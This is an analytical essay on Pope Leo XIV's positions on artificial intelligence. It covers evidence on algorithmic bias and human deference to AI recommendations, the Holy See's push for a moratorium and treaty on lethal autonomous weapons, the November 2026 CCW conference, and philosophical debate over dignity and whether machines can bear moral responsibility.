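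Some evidence suggests that such improvements are possible. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City arrest records to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In a simulation, the algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% without any rise in crime by those released, or cut that crime by up to 25% with the same number in jail. It could have done so while also reducing racial disparities. No judge had used the algorithm, though, so the study doesn't show how judges would act on its predictions.

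*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a hiring trial with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. An AI system interviewed some of them and human recruiters interviewed the others, but human recruiters made all the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were about half as likely to report gender discrimination. Applicants' reports are an imperfect measure of discrimination, and these were entry-level jobs with fairly standard interviews.

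The hospital program that underrated Black patients could also be repaired. When Obermeyer and his colleagues worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the measure of bias fell by 84%. Changing what a program predicts is usually easier than changing the habits of thousands of recruiters or doctors. But someone has to look for the problem first, and these researchers could do so only because they had unusual access to the data.

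So some systems do cause the harm that Leo presented as a possibility, but it would be wrong to claim that automated decisions are generally less fair than human ones.

### Do people correct the machine?

Parolin also refers to "the loss of human agency in critical areas", which is a separate claim. In the three disputed areas, the insurer's staff, the employers' recruiters and the city's caseworkers formally made the final decisions. Whether they had lost any agency depends on how they used the recommendations, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

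Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI system. The researchers gave the candidates comparable qualifications and signalled race through names and memberships. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they followed its preference in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. Participants would not have to work with the people they chose, so they may have been less careful than real recruiters.

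Doctors with training in AI do better than that, but they also make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They gave the doctors six written cases and advice from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73% for their diagnoses, compared with 85% for those given sound advice.

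Experience helps specialists catch an AI system's errors, but less than one might hope, which is worrying if their review is meant to be a safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of ratings were right, whatever the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for the most experienced.

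These experiments are limited because the researchers planted the errors, often at a higher rate than a good system would produce, to see what people would do. A reviewer who defers to a system that is nearly always right will make few mistakes overall, and deferring may be sensible. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. Working together tended to bring gains when people alone were better than the AI, presumably because they could then judge when to overrule it.

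Outside the laboratory, staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did overrule an algorithm. They use its risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores, and nobody had told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap was 9 points when the staff made the decisions.

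The most likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had information the program lacked. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had their own view of the case to compare with the program's number. Participants in the hiring experiment had little beyond a few CVs and the recommendation. The studies are very different, so this is only a plausible explanation.

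"Loss of human agency" is therefore too sweeping if it means that people stop thinking once a machine gives them a score, but it fairly describes jobs in which the reviewer has little time, no independent information or an employer who punishes disagreement. UnitedHealth may have created such jobs. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected. If that is accurate, staff could see when the program was wrong about a patient but had very little room to act on it.

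## What does the Holy See want done about AI in war?

The Holy See wants a binding treaty against weapons that choose human targets by themselves, and it wants governments to stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons until they agree on such a treaty. These are among its most specific demands. The Geneva message of July 2026 does not mention weapons, but its only footnote refers to Leo XIV's speech of 25 May. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* reported that he warned in that speech of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems" that people can hardly govern any longer. The Catholic Herald (2026) put these weapons first in its summary of his warnings.

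An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, an army might send a drone to patrol farmland and dive onto anything its software classifies as a tank. An officer chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody chooses which tank the drone hits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

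Software that only suggests targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, but an officer who approves every suggestion may have little more control over the outcome than with an autonomous weapon.

### War in the encyclical

Leo discusses these weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Earlier in the document, he describes a new arms race and blames it on economic and political interests and on "relational poverty", roughly the weakness of the bonds between people and between nations.

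He first warns that AI could make it easier to go to war. A government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it has less to fear from voters and grieving families when it decides to fight.

Leo then rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that could make moral judgments in place of people. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," he writes in paragraph 198. The American bishops' guide to these passages, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), puts that sentence at the top. Because Leo believes that only persons can bear moral responsibility, he concludes that nobody may entrust a lethal or irreversible decision to a machine. The word "irreversible" extends the ban beyond killing, so it could cover an automated cyberattack that wrecks a city's water supply, for example.

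Leo then gives three criteria for judging military uses of AI and three requirements for governments. He states them in general terms, so the right-hand column below only illustrates what they could mean for an army with the patrolling drone.

| What Leo asks for | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | A particular commander answers for each launch and for whatever the drone hits |
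| Time for judgment | An officer has long enough to look at the target and call off the attack |
| Protection of civilians | The army keeps the drone away from places where it might mistake a tractor for a tank |
| Traceable decisions | The army keeps a record of the orders, settings and data behind each strike |
| Human control of lethal force | A person decides whether to kill the tank's crew |
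| A shared international framework | Other armies accept the same rules |

The drone does not meet the criterion of human control, however good its software is. Some defensive weapons are harder to judge, such as warship guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because the crew would have only seconds to react, too little time for judgment. Destroying a missile usually kills nobody, but it is irreversible. Leo's criteria might still allow the gun because the captain decides beforehand when to switch it on and what it may fire at.

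In *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, Balthasar (2026) argues that human oversight has to cover a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of attack. This is a sensible reading of paragraph 200. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target has very little control if nobody tested the software properly. But a government could abuse the same argument by claiming that careful testing and well-written orders are enough control, and then letting the weapon choose whom to kill. Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to machines would forbid this.

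### The Holy See's statements since 2024

The Holy See's diplomats were already asking for a ban before Leo's election. Much of the debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and Archbishop Balestrero addressed the group twice in 2024. In March he called for strict ethical oversight and for people to stay in control of decisions (Merlo, 2024, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*).

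Balestrero (2024) was more specific in August, when he asked in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* for "a solid legally binding instrument" and, "in the meantime", an immediate moratorium. He quoted Pope Francis, who had told G7 leaders that June, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

Balestrero also used Francis's distinction between a choice and a decision. An algorithm makes a choice when it picks one of several options by a technical procedure. A person making a decision also considers the values at stake and the duties that follow from them. The drone's software might choose the vehicle that looks most like a tank. An officer could ask whether the crew are trying to surrender, or whether destroying the tank is worth the danger to a family in the farmhouse beside it. Balestrero welcomed the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the group's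 draft but asked for a clearer common understanding of both. Without one, governments that disagree about what control requires can all sign a text that calls for it.

The demands hardly changed under Leo. In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2025, the Holy See (2025) again supported a moratorium and a binding treaty, and warned of "new unknown risks" if governments used AI in the command of nuclear weapons. A month later it urged all UN members to support the Secretary-General's call for a binding ban by 2026. The September speech cites Leo's 2025 message to the AI for Good summit in its first footnote, so the Vatican's diplomats evidently treat these summit messages as part of the Pope's official position, even though they read like greetings.

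Monsignor Daniel Pacho, the Secretariat of State's undersecretary for multilateral affairs, spoke to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes him as saying that when autonomous weapons do the fighting, human moral judgment and "the burden of responsibility" disappear, which makes conflict more likely. He wanted a moratorium "immediately". He also complained that the conference had been "held hostage to a stalemate" for years. According to de Carvalho, he described disarmament as a tool for building trust, not as an end in itself.

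In the same month as the summit message, INFOVATICANA's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional para impedir que la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported on 19 July that the Vatican had promoted a "Rome Declaration" on limiting military AI and moving towards nuclear disarmament. One aim of the declaration was to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

### Why ask for a moratorium and a treaty?

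A moratorium is a pause that a government can announce quickly, without waiting for other countries or its own parliament, and can usually end just as easily. A treaty takes much longer because governments have to negotiate a text that defines what they are giving up, sign it and ratify it, often with a vote in parliament. It binds only the states that join, but it continues to bind them under later governments unless they formally withdraw.

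A temporary moratorium can last even without a permanent ban, as nuclear testing shows. The United States stopped its test explosions in 1992 under a moratorium. It signed a treaty banning them in 1996, but the Senate refused to approve it. The moratorium kept the country from testing for decades afterwards.

The Holy See asks for both a moratorium and a treaty because weapons are advancing faster than treaty talks. A moratorium would be fragile, though, and would still depend on how autonomous weapons are defined. A government could announce that it had stopped using them and keep flying drones that it describes as semi-autonomous.

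### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's members had a chance to start treaty negotiations at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had called the conference "the clearest path available", Silverman reported. The ICRC considered the experts' draft a strong enough basis for negotiations. Support among governments was also broad. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) noted that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

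There were two proposals by then. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

In his 30 October post, Leo wrote that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", and that people have a responsibility to reject some applications of AI. He also said that "machines are tools, not persons", a line Constantin (2026) chose for the headline of *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*.

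The Holy See then submitted a position paper (Catholic Culture, *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). It argued that weapons with AI have "profoundly altered the nature of warfare" and can lead to "even more inhumane conduct" (Catholic World Report, *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, 2026). It asked again for a moratorium and a binding treaty, and for a ban on weapons that choose people as targets (INFOVATICANA, *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). A ban focused on human targets is easier to defend than one on all autonomous weapons, because it could still allow warships to use autonomous missile defences. The ICRC has recommended a similar ban since 2021.

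At the conference, the parties told the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but they did not authorise treaty negotiations. They will decide whether the instrument will be legally binding only after the group has finished drafting it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW's rules require all 128 parties to agree, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, were opposed.

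Reports differ on who was to blame, though their accounts are compatible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, describes an all-night session that ended just before five on Saturday morning with Russia's objections unresolved. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names the United States as well as Russia. Russia seems to have been the main obstacle on the last night, but the American delegation had also preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

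Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate. The result goes a little further than the experts' task for 2026, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. They are now to draft the instrument itself, but any of the 128 parties can still refuse to make it binding in 2028. The Holy See had wanted a ban by 2026. Instead, talks will continue for two more years, with no moratorium in the meantime.

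### American policy in 2026

The United States moved in the other direction that year. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the armed forces a memo on a new strategy to speed up their use of AI. According to Crux, he wrote that they "must more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning, tactics and experiments.

A Pentagon directive issued in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon can comply with it. Balestrero's request for clearer terms was about this kind of gap.

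The government also refused to let a supplier set the limits. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the government rejected any restrictions and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority saw a security risk in Anthropic's ability to influence its models. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for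 the company's speech.

Anthropic asked one customer for part of what Leo wants from all governments. The dispute shows that the government would not agree to rule out using Claude in an autonomous weapon, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon meant to do so.

### Would machines obey the laws of war better?

Russia and the United States argue that the existing laws of war are enough. These laws already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Some engineers argue that machines could follow these rules better than people do.

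Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case that robots could behave better than soldiers in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting another two seconds could get him killed. A robot can wait, since its owner would lose only a machine. It also won't take revenge for a dead friend, and engineers could program it to refuse an order to fire on a hospital. Human conduct could be much better. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

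Arkin claimed only that fewer civilians might die if robots were used in war, not that robots would make war acceptable. Leo's statement that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable therefore does not answer his argument.

The warning about easier war is a better reply, because a lower rate of mistakes can still mean more deaths. Suppose an army attacks 200 targets in a week and wrongly hits civilians in 10% of the attacks, or 20 times. With machines, it lowers the rate to 4% but attacks 1,000 targets, so it wrongly hits civilians 40 times. An army might instead use better weapons to fight the same war with less harm, and which of these happens depends more on governments than on engineers.

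The rule on excessive harm is also hard to program. Software may learn to recognise a tank, but commanders have no agreed scale for weighing the value of destroying it against the danger to a family nearby. People often judge this badly too. There is little public evidence on how autonomous weapons perform in battle, so it would be rash to say machines will never do better.

If machines made fewer mistakes than people, two of Leo's criteria would conflict. Protecting civilians would favour using the machine, while responsibility would still require a person. Leo's ban gives priority to responsibility. That is a consistent moral position, but its defenders should admit that some civilians might die because of it.

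### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's targeting software, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Newsweek also reports that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Campaigners on either side could be tempted to use that strike as proof.

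The cause is in dispute. According to press reports citing US officials, it was outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

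On this evidence, an autonomous weapon did not choose the target at Minab. If an officer approved the strike on the school using an old file, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have saved the children. The strike may still turn out to support Leo's criteria of time for judgment and traceable decisions. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were presumably working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. If the Pentagon published a record of who saw which information and when, it could settle much of the dispute.

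### Could anyone check a ban?

Inspectors can look for a chemical weapons factory or count missile silos, but autonomy is mostly a matter of software. Two identical drones may differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's approval. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other one the same evening. It would have a strong motive to do so, because an enemy can't use jamming to cut off a drone that needs no radio link to its operator.

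Leo's requirement of traceable decisions partly answers this objection. If armies had to keep records of each strike, investigators could find out whether a person had approved it. But the army under suspicion would hold the records and could alter them or refuse to hand them over. Traceability would probably work best for holding commanders accountable in countries whose courts and parliaments can force their own military to answer to them. It would do little to reassure an enemy.

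A ban can be worth having even if nobody can fully verify it. The CCW's 1995 protocol on lasers that permanently blind people has no inspectors, yet China, Russia and the United States have not made such lasers a normal weapon of war. This is partly because armies had other ways to disable an enemy and did not need them. Many generals now think they do need autonomous drones, so the comparison is only mildly encouraging.

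### What if rivals refuse?

A government that gives up autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them may lose battles, and the people it is supposed to protect may suffer. Leo's answer is the shared international framework, under which everyone would accept the same limits. That would remove the disadvantage if the major powers joined. The objection is that they won't, and the November conference is evidence for that objection.

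This problem affects the moratorium more than the treaty. States can write a treaty to take effect only after certain countries ratify it, so nobody has to go first. But the Holy See wants the moratorium to begin at once, and the governments most likely to observe it are those least likely to misuse the weapons. Leo could reply that killing people by algorithm, like torture, is wrong whatever the enemy does. This is a serious answer for someone who already shares his view of responsibility, but it gives little help to a defence minister whose country is under attack.

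The states that want a ban could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, where no single government could block the text. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s. More than 160 countries eventually joined the landmine treaty, and it made the weapon much less acceptable even to some states that stayed out. But China, Russia and the United States never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

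## Why must a human being decide?

Leo XIV holds that a grave decision about someone's life has to come from a person with a conscience, who can answer for it. This is his reason for forbidding machines to decide who dies in a war, and it would also apply in a welfare office. In the Geneva message, sent through Parolin, he mentioned only "a dignified life for all" and the loss of human agency. The reasoning behind those phrases is in the encyclical and in two Vatican documents from before his election.

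### Dignity in Catholic teaching

In the second chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo teaches that every person has the same dignity, that nobody earns it by ability or output, and that human rights rest on it. A surgeon has no more dignity than a patient in a coma. So Leo can't argue that people should decide because they are cleverer than machines, since if human worth depended on performance, people would lose it wherever machines did better.

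The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department responsible for Catholic teaching, distinguished four meanings of "dignity" in *Dignitas Infinita* (2024). The right-hand column below illustrates each meaning with the same invented case, a woman applying for a disability benefit.

| Kind of dignity | What it refers to | The woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The worth a person has simply by existing | She has it whether or not she qualifies |
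| Moral | How a person uses their freedom | She acts against it if she lies on the form |
| Social | The conditions in which a person lives | She can't afford to heat her flat |
| Existential | How a person experiences their own life | She has enough money, but constant pain has left her without hope |

On this account, people keep their ontological dignity whatever they do or suffer, but they can lose moral dignity by doing evil. Poverty can force them to live in conditions that contradict the worth they still have. Parolin's "dignified life for all" must refer to social and existential dignity, since there is no need to promote something that everyone always has.

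In January 2025, over three months before Leo's election, the same department and the Dicastery for Culture and Education applied these ideas to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They wrote that human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through a body, relationships and experiences such as illness, while AI works by computation on data. Leo's encyclical later drew the same contrast. *Antiqua et Nova* concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and warns that treating the two as near equivalents could lead people to value one another for the work they can do.

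The two departments also wrote about using AI in a way that "preserves human agency". Parolin may have taken the term from them for the Geneva message, but it is common in writing about AI.

### The argument in steps

Leo's argument against handing grave decisions to machines goes roughly like this:

1. A grave decision about a person calls for moral judgment, which requires a conscience and the ability to answer for the result.
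2. An AI system has neither.
3. An AI system therefore cannot bear responsibility for a grave decision.
4. A person must therefore make it.

In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Leo denies that AI has a conscience or can answer for anything. A machine is not a moral agent, which *Antiqua et Nova* defines as someone who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences". Accepting consequences means more than undergoing them. A company can delete a program that made a terrible decision, but being deleted is not the same as admitting a fault or putting anything right.

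Archbishop Balestrero used this argument on 7 July 2026 at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. De Carvalho quotes his claim that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents and not to artificial ones". Balestrero took the phrase almost unchanged from paragraph 44 of *Antiqua et Nova*. A loose roof tile can cause an injury, but people blame the landlord who knew about it and did nothing. A program differs from a tile because it selects among options, which may be why *Antiqua et Nova* includes the word "full". In the document's view, only a person can deserve blame for a bad outcome, even when a program contributed a great deal to it.

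Balestrero concluded from this that "responsibility for its use must remain with human decision-makers". This is weaker than saying that a person must make every grave decision, although he also asked for human oversight of critical choices.

### A refused benefit

Suppose the woman earns $40 a month too much to qualify for her benefit. A program checks her form, applies the rule correctly and refuses her. A fair and careful official would have refused her too.

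Under paragraph 104 of the encyclical, an accurate answer is not enough. In practice, the office would have to give her a reason she can check, let her explain anything the form had no box for, and put her in touch with someone who can reconsider the decision. If the extra $40 was a single overtime payment, an official still couldn't pay her this month, but could tell her to apply again in four weeks or mention a housing allowance she had never heard of.

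A machine could do some of this. A good chatbot might explain the rule to the woman more patiently than a clerk with 40 people waiting, and do it at midnight in her own language. So the case for human officials can't depend only on how helpful they are, or it will weaken whenever the software improves. But an official can also take responsibility for the refusal. If the woman says the rule is unfair, the official may feel ashamed of it and raise it with a superior.

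Human decisions are expensive, though. If a city receives 100,000 applications a year and an official spends half an hour on each, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time jobs. If the decisions were automated, the city could spend the money for those salaries on benefits, and applicants might not have to wait so long. *Antiqua et Nova* forbids violating dignity for the sake of efficiency, but a slow answer doesn't serve the dignity of a hungry applicant either.

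One compromise is to let the program approve applications and leave the refusals to people. If the program could approve 70,000 applications, officials would need only 15,000 hours for the rest. This fits Leo's concern with grave decisions, since receiving a benefit rarely harms someone who qualifies for it. But officials would see only the applications that the program did not approve, and the experiments on biased recommendations suggest that many officials would agree with the program.

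### Can a person answer for a machine's decision?

The argument is weakest where it moves from responsibility to decision. If a machine can't bear responsibility, a person must, but it doesn't follow that a person has to make each decision. People often answer for things they did not decide. A restaurant owner answers for a cook's mistakes, and a minister may resign over an error by an official they never met. The head of a benefits office could announce that she had chosen the program, tested it and would answer for every refusal. Someone would then be responsible, even though nobody had read the woman's form.

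The Vatican's own *Antiqua et Nova* comes close to conceding this. Under paragraph 46, people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", which assumes that they can delegate a decision and stay responsible for it.

A defender of Leo could reply that answering for a decision includes justifying it to the person it affects, as well as accepting blame. The head of the office can apologise for a wrongful refusal and pay compensation, but may be unable to explain why the program refused this particular woman. The two departments raise this problem about very deep neural networks, the layered models behind much of modern AI, because even experts struggle to understand how they reach their answers. The reply is good where the program is opaque, but much less convincing where the program applies a simple income limit, which the woman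 could check with a calculator.

Another reply is that some mistakes can't be undone. An office can pay missed benefits later, but that won't help much if the woman has already lost her flat. Accepting responsibility afterwards isn't enough in such cases, so someone who understands the case should judge it before the harm happens. With that premise added, the argument works for a large class of grave decisions. But the premise is about risk and knowledge, and a machine that was both reliable and easy to understand might satisfy it.

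Leo could argue instead that dignity itself entitles people to another person's judgment in grave matters. This argument would apply to even the best machine, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that a human being must decide, because it nearly restates that conclusion.

### Could a machine have a conscience?

Many philosophers would dispute paragraph 99 because they are functionalists, who define a state of mind by what it does. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, complain and avoid the same thing next time. Anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of flesh or silicon. By the same reasoning, a machine would have a conscience if it noticed moral reasons, acted on them even when this set back its other goals, and tried to make amends when it did wrong.

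*Antiqua et Nova* rejects the functional view of intelligence and uses the Turing test as its example, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a person can't distinguish its behaviour from a human being's. The two departments object that the test covers only some intellectual tasks and ignores how the machine produces its responses. But a functionalist can agree that the test is too easy, because two machines can behave alike even though they work very differently inside. Functionalists care about those internal workings too, and deny only that they have to be biological.

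The departments' argument from experience is better. They hold that people learn to judge by living, and that "an illness, an embrace of reconciliation, and even a simple sunset" can teach them something. An official who has been poor may notice things in the woman's letter that a program trained on descriptions of poverty would miss. A functionalist could answer that this shows how people acquire understanding, not what it is. Many officials have never been poor either and also rely on what others have told them.

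It isn't clear whether the Vatican regards the limit as permanent. In paragraph 32, the departments wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", but in paragraph 39 they stated without qualification that only the human being is truly a moral agent. Parolin left out "currently" when he made the same point to the 2025 summit. If AI lacks moral discernment only for now, this part of Leo's argument could later fail. Arguing that the limit is permanent would require a theory of the mind or soul that most functionalists reject.

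Functionalists can still accept Leo's conclusion about today's systems. A model's moving apology is weak evidence that it has a conscience, since its developers trained it on human writing that is full of apologies. There is also no agreed test for whether anything in the model plays the role of remorse. If such a system had the final say in grave matters, the people it judged would bear the risk that it lacked a conscience.

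### Is "dignity" a useful word?

Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, argued in a 2003 editorial, *Dignity is a useless concept*, that medical ethics could do without the word "dignity". *Dignity as recognition respect* (2026) quotes her view that it "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". Autonomy is a person's freedom to make choices about their own life, and doctors respect it by asking for consent. If Macklin is right, Leo could drop the word without losing any meaning.

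Suppose the benefits office lets the woman choose between a program that replies today and an official who replies in two months, and she chooses the program. The office has respected her autonomy. If Leo would still object, he must mean something more by dignity than respect for autonomy, though Macklin might call that addition interference with her choice.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* replies to Macklin that if respect for dignity were only respect for autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself violate dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. Poverty is the more relevant case here, because someone who can't pay the rent will choose whichever service pays sooner. But Macklin's formula also includes "respect for persons", and she could say that leaving someone destitute fails to respect them as a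 person. The disagreement is then partly about words. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* looks back at the debate after 15 years and concludes that some of Macklin's critics had misread her, but that others made a forceful case that dignity has functions beyond autonomy.

The concept of dignity is most useful for people who can't make choices, such as a baby or a man with advanced dementia. *Dignity as recognition respect* extends it to them, and its examples include Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors went to court over his treatment. In *Dignitas Infinita*, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith likewise refuses to limit dignity to people who can reason. If a program wrongly refuses a benefit to the man with dementia, he can't consent, complain or appeal. Someone else has to notice the mistake, so the case for a responsible official is unusually strong.

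The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the word on different grounds in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, his 2008 New Republic review of a volume on dignity by a council that advised President George W. Bush on bioethics. Pinker called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion". He argued that ideas of what is dignified vary by time and place, that people willingly give up dignity for other goods, as when they have a colonoscopy, and that rulers use the idea to justify repression. He also found a contradiction in the volume, whose contributors wrote that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity, but also that nothing can take dignity away.

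The distinctions in *Dignitas Infinita* remove that contradiction. Slavery forces people to live in a way that contradicts their worth, but they keep that worth. Pinker's colonoscopy example is a poor objection for a similar reason, because the patient loses some composure but no human value. *Dignity* (Rosen, 2012), a philosopher's history of the idea, explains that people often talk past one another because the modern word combines several older meanings. A review in Public Discourse lists Rosen's four meanings as status, intrinsic value, a dignified manner and respectfulness. Pinker's example concerns a dignified manner, while Leo means intrinsic value and the respect it calls for.

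Pinker's worry about power is harder to answer. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting people in nightclubs throw him onto a mattress. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on the spectacle in the name of human dignity. Wackenheim argued that dignity consisted in having a job, but he lost again before the UN Human Rights Committee in *Wackenheim v. France* (2002). Both sides appealed to dignity, so that appeal alone couldn't settle who was right. A government could likewise invoke dignity to forbid a quick automated service that applicants prefer. Dignity is therefore a safer reason for offering people a human decision than for imposing one on them.

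Rosen's idea of respectfulness explains part of what is wrong with the automated refusal. Rosen writes that respecting people's dignity means not treating them in ways that "degrade, insult or express contempt". An office that refuses 30,000 people without naming anyone they can write to is treating them as a nuisance, even if every refusal is correct. However, a rude official can express more contempt than a polite program, so Rosen's idea is a stronger argument for decent treatment than for human decisions.

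How much weight respect should have also matters. According to *Dignity*, a Times Higher Education review of Rosen's book, Rosen denies that dignity is the fundamental value, since the humiliation of the Jews was not the worst thing the Nazis did to them. Someone who agrees might prefer a program that wrongly refuses 500 sick people to kind officials who wrongly refuse 1,000. Leo's account gives no obvious way to choose between them, because the 500 extra people the officials would refuse also have dignity.

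### What depends on religious belief

In *Dignitas Infinita*, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith holds that human dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". It then gives three further grounds that require Christian faith: God made people in his image, became human in Christ and calls everyone to lasting communion with him. Balestrero included the religious ground at the UN meeting when he spoke of the "inalienable God-given dignity of all persons".

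An atheist can accept most of the argument against delegation: that grave decisions require a conscience and someone to answer for them, that today's AI has no conscience, and that a person should judge before doing something irreversible. But the claim that no machine could ever have a conscience is harder to defend without a religious or at least a non-functionalist view of the mind.

Non-believers may also have trouble justifying equal dignity regardless of ability. The department argues that if dignity depended on the ability to reason, people would keep making arbitrary judgments about who had enough of it. It therefore makes membership of the human species the only requirement for dignity. This argument explains why a firm foundation would be desirable but doesn't prove that one exists, and the philosopher Peter Singer has long asked why species should matter morally. A Catholic can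 answer that God loves every human being, but a secular humanist may have to accept equality as a basic commitment without further justification.

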